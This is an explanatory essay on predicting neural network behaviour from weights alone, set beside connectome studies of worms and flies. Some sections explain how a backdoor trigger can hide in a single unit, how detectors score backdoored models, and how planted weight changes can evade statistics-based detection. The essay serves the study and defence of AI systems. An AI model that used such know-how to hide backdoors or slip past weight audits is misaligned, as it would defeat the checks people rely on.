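# Can a model's behaviour be predicted from its weights without running it?

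## Weights, behaviour and what counts as not running the model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on a large set of examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the network. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in files that anyone with access can copy and inspect.

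The usual way to find out what a network does is to give it inputs and look at the outputs. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour, because testers see only how the network responds to inputs that someone thought to try. The weights contain everything that training put into the network, including whatever no test has brought out. This raises the question of whether researchers can predict a network's behaviour from its weights without running it and, most ambitiously, whether they could show in this way that a dangerous capability is absent. "Without running it" needs a definition, because many methods fall between inspecting the weights and doing all the computation that the network would do.

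### From weights to text

A model's weights determine its behaviour only in combination with its architecture, the fixed plan that specifies which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. In the simplest kind of layer, each hidden unit (or neuron) multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds another learned number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay the same. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

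Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form that suits reading the weights. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's vector is the starting value of its residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, made up of parallel heads, copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, made up of hidden units, alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities.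 The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, by training it further on new examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which isolates what the extra training changed. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter takes less compute. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

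Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input. For a language model, they fix the probability of each possible next token, up to rounding, but not the exact text, because the software normally draws each token at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services can return different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that always takes the likeliest token. Rounding is one cause. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number of prompts in a batch and the number and version of the graphics chips can all alter a response, because tiny differences in early tokens grow into different chains of reasoning.

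### Reading a program and executing it

Behavioural testing means running a model on chosen inputs and judging its outputs. Static weight analysis is any study of a network that uses its weights and architecture but runs no input through the whole network. The difference is like that between executing a program and reading its code. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that executes it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Olah is optimistic because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length while code stays finite, and a programmer who understands the code knows how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried.

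A small example shows the advantage. A network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and one hidden ReLU unit tuned to a secret 20-bit pattern containing k ones. The unit has weight +1 wherever the pattern has a one, weight −1 wherever it has a zero, and bias −(k−1). If the input matches the pattern, the total is k − (k−1) = 1. Each mismatch lowers the total by 1, because it either removes a +1 or adds a −1. With d mismatches the total is therefore 1 − d, so after ReLU the unit outputs 1 on the pattern and 0 on the other 1,048,575 inputs. If a later layer turns that 1 into an unwanted output, the network has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

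A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs finds the pattern with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^10,000, or about 0.95%. A 50% chance of finding it takes about 727,000 tries, and each additional input bit doubles that number. Someone who opens the weights file can read off the pattern by writing 1 for each +1 and 0 for each −1.

A tester who runs the network and also watches its activations falls between the two. If she sees the unit's total before ReLU, she can flip one input bit at a time, note whether the total rises or falls, and recover the pattern in 21 forward passes. But she has to know which unit to watch. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue more generally in *Weight Oracles* that methods based on activations can easily miss a backdoor unless someone already has the trigger, because these methods describe what a model computes on a given input.

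### Between statistics and simulation

A modest form of static analysis is to compute summary statistics of the weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on backdoors, lists typical ones: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix, histograms of its values, and its singular values. Singular values come from singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into ranked pairs of input and output directions. Computing these statistics requires no input to the model, but they discard much of the information in the weights. In the 20-input example, the mean of the weights determines k but not the positions of the ones, which leaves 184,756 possible patterns when k = 10.

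Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it by matrix multiplication, so multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one shows how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The simplest case multiplies the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix, skipping all the layers in between. The resulting table shows how strongly each token directly promotes each possible next token, and it tends to reflect word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

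A researcher can also take one component and evaluate it on token embeddings. Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this for attention heads in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied the matrix that determines a head's output by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a score for every pair of tokens. They then counted how often the head's top-scoring tokens fit a given relation, for example how often they included a country's capital when the input was that country. They checked the method by running the models. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for a relation computed from the weights and those from actual runs correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most of the relations they tried. The correlation was 0.67 for mapping a word to its last letter, and it fell to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. Some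 mismatch is to be expected, because a head deep inside a model receives embeddings that earlier layers have already changed.

Multiplying a component by the whole embedding matrix is the same arithmetic as feeding it every token in the vocabulary in turn, so it is fair to ask whether this counts as running the model. The analysis is still static because it uses only part of the network.

Another option is to pass a description of many inputs through all the layers. The description can be a range. If each of the 20 inputs lies between 0 and 1, the unit's total lies between −19 and 1, so the unit may fire. If the bias were −20, the highest possible total would be 0, which would prove that the unit never fires. The description can also be a probability distribution. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the total has mean −9 and variance 5. A bell curve with that mean and variance puts the chance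 of a positive total at about 1 in 35,000, roughly thirty times the true chance of 1 in 1,048,576. The error is large because a positive total is a rare event in the tail of the distribution, where a crude description is least accurate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pass more detailed descriptions from layer to layer to estimate a network's average output without running it on any samples, though mainly for networks with random, untrained weights.

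Simulating a model from its weights counts as running it, whether another model does the arithmetic or a person does it by hand. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to work out a tiny transformer's output from its weight matrices and an input. The language model could not chain the steps together in a single pass, so they had it do the multiplications one matrix at a time while ordinary code handled the rest. This method gave the right answer for 99% of unseen cases.

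Any test of weight reading has to state explicitly what counts as running the model. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) use a strict definition in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. A run is one request to execute a network, and the model under test may not work out an output or a hidden activation for a specific input in any other way, whether in its own program or by hand. This rule would also exclude some of the work on single components. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about small networks and allowed at most 50 runs on each. It solved 1,218, including 570 without any runs. In one set of problems, the model had to find how many steps each output takes to repeat in a network of about 20 units containing six hidden counters. The answer can exceed 10¹³ steps and a permitted run shows only 1,024, so running the network would not have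 helped. The model read each counter's period from the weights, combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem, and solved all 20 problems without a run.

### Prediction, detection and certification

Studies of weights make claims of very different strength, which are easily confused because all of them are described as knowing what a model does. The weakest is a prediction of a score, such as that a network will classify 90% of the photographs in a test set correctly. Such a prediction has a margin of error and holds for networks similar to those used to fit the predictor. Kabra and colleagues rightly call it much weaker than a description of what the network has learned. The weights determine how the network classifies each photograph, but the score also depends on which photographs are in the test set.

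Detection means deciding whether a network has a property of a known kind, such as a backdoor. Researchers grade a detector by its true positive rate, the share of models with the property that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models that it flags. A common summary measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random model with the property above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weight-reading language model of Kabra and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 on one type of backdoor in networks of about 2,000 weights. At one setting it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 20% of the clean ones. In a collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them with such a backdoor, a detector with those rates would flag about 9 of the 10 and 198 clean models. Passing the test makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule it out.

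A certificate is a checkable argument that a property holds for every input in a stated set, not only for those that someone tried. The identity "total = 1 − d" is a certificate for the 20-input unit, because it proves that the unit fires on exactly one input without listing a million cases. Automatic tools exist for larger networks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are tested. Each tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, for example that every image within a small distance of a given picture gets the same label. It must prove the property, produce an input that breaks it, or give up. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which seems a suitable penalty for a false guarantee.

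Many of the tools that produce these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real chips round, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently in the proof and on the machine. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on this in 2026, and concede that no rule settles such cases independently of the software that runs the network. A more serious limit is that someone has to write the property down as a formula, which is easy for "same label within this distance" but hard for a dangerous capability.

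### Why trained networks are harder to read

The secret pattern was easy to read because the example had only one unit, weights of exactly ±1, and inputs with known meanings. Trained networks have none of these features. There are also theoretical results on how hard triggers are to find in general.

Many different weight files compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged, and a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orderings. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d scaling factors for a layer with d hidden units, and notes that reordering works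 for any activation function while rescaling fails for smoother ones such as tanh. Surveys list many more such symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that transforming one of an attention head's matrices by any invertible matrix, and another by its inverse, doesn't change the output. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that the sensible object of study is the whole class of equivalent files.

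Predictions from weights can be much less accurate if the method ignores that reordering a network's units leaves its behaviour unchanged. Atkinson trained a model to predict, from the weights of an image classifier, which of 1,000 categories that classifier had learned to recognise. When he trained it on 60,000 classifiers, the right category was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time. When he added reordered copies of each classifier, all with unchanged behaviour, the figure rose to 86.2%. He also shuffled units without moving their weights to match, which should destroy a classifier's behaviour. His model still predicted the original category far more often than chance, so it relied partly on surface patterns in the weights rather than on what the weights compute.

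Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, deliberately exploit the same gap. They plant bugs that change at most 3% of a network's weights and leave them looking like ordinary trained weights. In their smallest example, a digit classifier with 16 first-layer units gets 98% of its test digits right. When the second layer receives the outputs of six of those units in the wrong order, accuracy drops to 63%. Every matrix keeps the same mean, histogram and singular values, so a detector that used only those statistics could not detect the change.

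Multiplying weight matrices together is a partial remedy. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. If the 20-input unit were inside a transformer, this rotation would turn its ±1 weights into decimals with no obvious pattern. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix, which has undergone the same rotation, cancels the two rotations and restores the pattern.

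No such trick helps when a behaviour is spread across many units, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a behaviour into a single one. Olah reports that many neurons can't be understood on their own because they help represent several unrelated things. The design of transformers creates pressure towards this. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so those neurons' outputs have to share dimensions. Even in the tiny networks that Kabra and colleagues studied, blanking out any one weight matrix lowered the detector's AUROC by at most 0.04, which suggests that the trace of the backdoor was not confined to one matrix.

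Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's results suggest that, at least for small networks, lack of access to the data is a greater difficulty than symmetry. GPT-6 Astra solved all 478 problems in which a program had written the weights, including some where the program had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design, so symmetry alone did not stop it. On learned weights, it failed 6% of the problems whose answers did not depend on unseen data, and 31% of those whose answers depended on how the network treats real data, such as photographs, that GPT-6 Astra never received.

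## What complete wiring diagrams revealed about animal behaviour

Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for about forty years. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals another. Complete or nearly complete connectomes exist for a few small animals. Researchers can test how much of an animal's activity and behaviour its wiring predicts by stimulating individual neurons in the same species and observing the effects.

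### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and every hermaphrodite has the same 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues traced the connections between these neurons through thousands of electron microscope images and published the wiring diagram in 1986. Most of the connections recur from one worm to the next, so a map made from a few hermaphrodites should be roughly right for all of them. The worm therefore seemed likely to be the first animal in which researchers could work out what a nervous system does from its wiring, if that was possible at all.

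The original map of the worm's wiring had a gap in the nerve cord that runs along its belly. The 2011 paper *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient. A 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, stated that the worm's connections could not be used to predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

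The size of the shortfall was long unknown because nobody had measured how signals travel between most pairs of neurons. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this in the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser spot the size of a neuron at one cell, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while a microscope recorded the other cells. The worms were awake but immobile. Recordings from 113 worms, up to 40 minutes each, covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

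Randi and colleagues called two neurons functionally connected if stimulating one reliably changed the other's activity, directly or through neurons in between. About 6% of pairs (1,310) met their strict statistical threshold. They used a separate test to identify pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond, and many pairs fell into neither group.

The wiring partly predicted which neurons were functionally connected. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs whose shortest route ran through other neurons, and the likelihood fell as the route grew longer. Some specific predictions also held. For example, gene data had suggested that the neuron SAAD inhibits the neuron OLL, because SAAD releases acetylcholine and OLL has a channel that makes acetylcholine inhibitory, and stimulating SAAD did inhibit OLL. But a large fraction of directly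 wired pairs were functionally non-connected, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had hardly any route to them in the wiring diagram.

### Simulating the worm from its map

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, but a signal can take many routes at once, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and its timing from standard assumptions. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of the living worms.

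The simulation scored below 0 on R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the same average response for every pair. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones, but the simulation was poor at predicting how large a given response would be.

One possible explanation is that the map is right but the strengths and signs are wrong. An electron microscope image does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and inferring this from genes can fail. For example, the neuron AFD is equipped to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a short signalling protein. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, allowing only connections on the map. Agreement with the measurements improved but remained poor. This is strong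 but not conclusive evidence that wrong strengths and signs were not the only problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), explains that the fitting treated the network as linear and at a steady state, so a better procedure might have found better values.

The other explanation is that some signals don't use the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and related chemicals from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein that the vesicles need to release their contents. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 of these worms. Fewer pairs of neurons were functionally connected, and the simulation agreed better with these worms than with normal ones, as expected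 if the mutation had removed signals that the map leaves out.

The clearest case is a neuron called RID. Its outgoing synapses are few and weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

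A search of the whole data set found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as the others, often in under a second, which is too fast for them to be only slow adjustments of mood or alertness. Fifty-three is a lower bound, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. The mutants' signals still matched the map poorly, so signalling through dense-core vesicles cannot explain the whole mismatch.

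The experiment also has weaknesses. The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, moving at about 0.02 millimetres per second instead of 0.15, and their signalling may differ too. Randi and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the simulation would add to the disagreement. But some of the discrepancies don't depend on any simulation, including the directly wired pairs that showed no response and the cells that responded to RID. The measured signals also predicted which neurons become active together in an unstimulated worm better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did.

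Biologists have begun to map neuropeptide signalling, which synaptic wiring diagrams leave out. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) matched the neurons that produce each neuropeptide with the neurons that have a receptor for it. According to The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome*, the average worm neuron has more of these potential connections than synaptic ones. A match shows only that a signal could pass, so researchers still have to measure whether it does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that no existing simulation approach included neuropeptides, and that brain models could predict activity only for seconds.

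### How one circuit produces several rhythms

Chemical signals can also change what a circuit does without carrying a message between particular neurons. In this process, called neuromodulation, they change how neurons and synapses respond while the wiring stays the same. Much of what biologists know about it comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm drives the teeth that grind food inside the stomach, and the faster pyloric rhythm pumps and filters the food further along.

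*Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) summarises how one neuron, MCN1, adjusts both the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms. Sensors in the stomach wall detect movement and activate MCN1, which releases two neuropeptides, proctolin and CabTRP, into the ganglion. Both peptides switch on the same inward electrical current, which brings a cell closer to firing, but each acts only on cells that have the right receptor. Proctolin mainly excites the pyloric circuit and can start it from silence. CabTRP acts on some pyloric neurons and on a neuron that the gastric mill circuit needs to produce its rhythm. When MCN1 becomes active, the gastric mill rhythm starts and the pyloric rhythm changes its pattern, though no synapse has appeared or disappeared.

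A wiring diagram does not capture this. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and its synapses deliver 8, so it does not fire. If a neuropeptide adds a steady current worth 3, the total reaches 11 and the neuron fires, which may also change the activity of everything downstream. The diagram shows the same synapses in both cases. Predicting which case applies requires knowing which modulators are present, and that depends on many things, including whether the animal has just eaten.

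Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who has long studied the stomatogastric ganglion, argued in a 2013 review that biologists need wiring diagrams but cannot work out how a circuit behaves from its diagram alone. They said biologists must also study modulation and the properties of individual neurons.

Modulation can be mapped, though. Diao and colleagues used it to find the circuit that a fruit fly pupa uses to shed its old casing, which takes a sequence of three distinct movement patterns. They used genetic tools to label the neurons with receptors for the hormones that control the sequence, then silenced or activated them. Switching on one group of hormone-releasing neurons for a minute ended the first movement pattern and started the second, and the third followed. The hormones' targets fell into layers, with one set of cells receiving the initial signal, another generating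 the rhythm and another driving the muscles. The chemical connections revealed this organisation, which could have been hard to spot among the synapses.

### How different circuits produce the same rhythm

Biologists also learned from the lobster's ganglion that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of pyloric neuron and realised that nine different circuits would fit the recordings. They found the right one by killing individual neurons with light and watching what changed. One neuron that seemed to inhibit another directly was acting through a third, which was electrically coupled to the second. This example supports the use of connectomes, because a map of the connections would have ruled out most of the nine circuits at once.

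A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or what properties the cells have. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced nearly identical rhythms, a phenomenon biologists call degeneracy. Marder also describes a later five-neuron model in which changing the synapse strengths produces a wide variety of behaviours, and in which three entirely different mechanisms can cause almost the same change in activity.

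These results mean that one wiring diagram is compatible with many behaviours, and that many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Those differences in parameters can matter when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) shows that, in circuits that switch between rhythms, neurons with very different internal parameters can behave alike in isolation but respond to the same disturbance in highly variable ways. Unlike reordered copies of an artificial network, two degenerate biological circuits can be assumed to match only under the conditions in which someone has compared them.

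### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its connectome

Even so, some simulations built from wiring alone have worked surprisingly well. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a far larger brain than the worm, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* maps about 50 million synapses between 139,255 neurons. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier release of the same map to simulate 127,400 neurons.

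In Shiu and colleagues' simple model, each neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to by w × n, where n is the number of synapses between the two and w is the same constant throughout the brain. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Software predicts which of the two each neuron is from the microscope images. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, then resets. They took every other constant from earlier work on flies, so w was the only free parameter.

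Shiu and colleagues concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In their simulation, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on having a large network with roughly the right statistics.

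A broader test covered 106 types of cell in the feeding region of the brain. Shiu and colleagues stimulated each type in the simulation at 50 spikes per second and noted whether MN9 fired. They then bred flies in which light activates the same type of cell, and watched whether the flies extended the proboscis. The simulation predicted that activating 11 of the types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. Activating 4 of the other 95 types also caused extension, which the simulation had not predicted.

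That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. However, only 14 of the types trigger proboscis extension, so a forecaster who answered "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. The simulation identified 10 of those 14 and wrongly predicted an effect for one of the other 92, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. The results depended somewhat on the firing rate imposed on the cells, and at 200 spikes per second the simulation wrongly predicted an effect for five more types.

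The model also predicted how a group of taste neurons called Ir94e affects feeding in flies, which was still unclear to biologists. In the simulation, these neurons made the fly less likely to extend its proboscis, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Shiu and colleagues traced some of the failures to causes already seen in the worm and the crab. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects to another inhibitory cell, Scapula, which connects to a cell that drives MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may suppress Scapula and so allow that cell to fire. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so Scapula had no activity for Phantom to suppress.

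Activating or silencing another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in living flies, but the simulation predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea signals with a neuropeptide. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced, which supports the guess. The relevant signal probably doesn't depend on Usnea's synapses, so counting them more carefully would not have revealed its role.

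### A simulated fly that finds its food

Two years later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same approach to a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and uses Shiu and colleagues' parameters unchanged. They picked 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success before running each test. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working when they shuffled each neuron's partners. Seven of the 15 passed.

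Several of the others failed for identifiable reasons. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump. It drives the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells. This connectome doesn't include them, and the 13 chemical synapses it does include were too few to make the motor neuron fire. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to fire. Certain neurons that steer or slow the fly work by suppressing ongoing activity, so their effect appeared only once the network had some background activity.

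They then connected the network to a simulated body. One hand-written rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, differing in their random inputs and starting conditions, walked through nine arenas that held 32 sources of odour behind walls. On average they reached 95% of the sources. Flies with rewired brains, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs, reached 18%. Flies that replayed the successful flies' leg commands with their senses switched off reached 2%, so the original flies' success depended on reacting to what they sensed.

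Nobody trained this network or fitted it to the task, so it is the best evidence so far that wiring can produce a whole behaviour. It does not show that the simulated fly works like a real one. In the silent simulation, a neuron that turns a living fly towards the neuron's own side turns the body the other way, because it increases the drive to the legs on that side and the hand-written rule turns the body away from the more strongly driven legs. The network also responded wrongly to odours. A smell activates 5 to 10% of a real fly's Kenyon cells, which store memories of odours, but it activated 68% of them in the network that Minnick and colleagues first read from the map. They had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic figure.

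### Filling in what the map leaves out

Shiu and Minnick used standard values for everything the connectome does not specify. Another approach is to search for values that make the circuit perform its function. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the wiring and used deep learning to adjust the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could estimate movement in video clips. They trained it without recordings from flies, yet its neurons' responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

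The model has about 45,700 neurons but only 734 trained parameters, because all cells of one type share the same values. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this strategy is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. It also requires knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists had known for decades that these cells detect motion, so the researchers could train the model on the right task.

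Even then the answer was not unique. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network from different starting points. A motion-sensitive cell type called T4c preferred one direction of movement in one group of these networks and the opposite direction in another. The two groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, so no one could have told from performance alone which group matched the fly.

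A single neuron that excites itself shows how this can happen. Suppose that at every step its new activity equals g × w × its old activity, where w = 0.5 is the strength of the connection in the wiring diagram and g is the neuron's gain, which nobody has measured. With the same wiring, activity shrinks by a quarter at each step and dies out if g is 1.5, but grows by a quarter at each step if g is 2.5. Recording the neuron's activity at two successive steps would distinguish these cases, because dividing the second value by the first gives g × w.

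Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this for large networks. One artificial network, the teacher, stands in for the animal. A second, the student, has the same wiring but differs in its gains and other single-neuron parameters. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of a few "recorded" neurons in the teacher, then checked whether it also matched the activity of the neurons they had left out. They tried this on several networks, including two based on fly connectomes, one for movement in the larva and one that tracks an adult fly's heading.

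The wiring diagram alone was often not enough to predict neural activity. Beiran explains in the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that two networks with the same connections can perform the same task with different dynamics. Recording a small number of neurons removes most of the ambiguity. The number required depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns are needed to describe what all the neurons do together), not on the size of the network. Without the wiring diagram, recordings from some neurons were not enough to predict the activity of the rest.

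This is encouraging for scaling up from flies, because a brain with a thousand times as many neurons may not require a thousand times as many recordings. However, the theory assumes that teacher and student follow the same kind of equation and differ only in unknown numbers, such as a neuron's gain. It may not cover a neuron like RID, which sends its signals outside the synapses.

### When a claim about wiring depends on the tuning

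Much of the argument for connectomes depends on comparing networks that have the real wiring with networks that have shuffled wiring. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) points out a weakness in how researchers usually do this. A modeller typically adjusts the unknown parameters until the network with the real wiring works, then gives the same parameters to the shuffled network. The shuffled network does worse, but perhaps only because the modeller didn't adjust the parameters for it.

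Liu compared real and shuffled wiring using three ways of setting the parameters: giving every network the parameters that suit the real wiring, tuning each network separately, and tuning each separately within the range that biological measurements allow. In the main test, a model of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, had to learn 60 odours in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment. Liu scored how many it still got right at the end. When every network used the real wiring's parameters, the real output connections of the Kenyon cells scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was the same when each network was tuned separately. When Liu restricted the tuning to biologically plausible parameters, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled version.

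The outcome depended only on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. This subtype makes up about 18% of all Kenyon cells, and the real wiring did best when it made up a smaller share of the active ones. But α′β′ cells seem to be unusually excitable. In imaging studies, an odour activates about 30% of them, compared with 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. The three subtypes have 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells respectively, which gives roughly 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so about 44% of the active cells are α′β′.

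At values around 44%, the model with the real wiring met the criterion for learning in only 1 of 120 parameter settings, and its memory was close to chance. Real flies learn odours well, so this result doesn't show that their wiring is bad. Liu concludes that the model is missing something, perhaps a form of inhibition specific to each subtype, and that tuning the model until it worked had hidden the problem.

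Other claims survived every test. Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improved learning under all three procedures. In the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, the real wiring could hold a direction in memory in 42% of 400 parameter settings, while two thoroughly rewired versions could not do so in any. Liu's result is therefore not a general case against connectomes, but it does mean that a gap between real and shuffled wiring needs rechecking when the shuffled network was never tuned. The 95% and 18% that Minnick and colleagues report are open to this objection because the rewired flies used parameters from a model of the real brain.

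Liu also found that testing altered versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model with the original parameters and readout ranked two of them in the wrong order. Rotating the whole wiring pattern by 180 degrees gives a network that can do the task almost as well as the original if the final readout is rotated to match. In the test, however, this rotated network had 32% more error than the original, while a network with scrambled spatial connections, which had lost useful structure, had only 7% more.

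### What the successes required

The successful predictions of fly behaviour all came from simulating the connectome, not from inspecting it. Bitter tastes, for example, stop a fly from extending its proboscis. Minnick and colleagues had the complete wiring diagram and saw that the connections one step removed from the motor neuron MN9 on the bitter pathway were mostly excitatory. Before the test, they wrote that they expected the simulation to get the response to bitter tastes wrong. But in the simulation, bitter signals suppressed MN9, just as they do in the animal.

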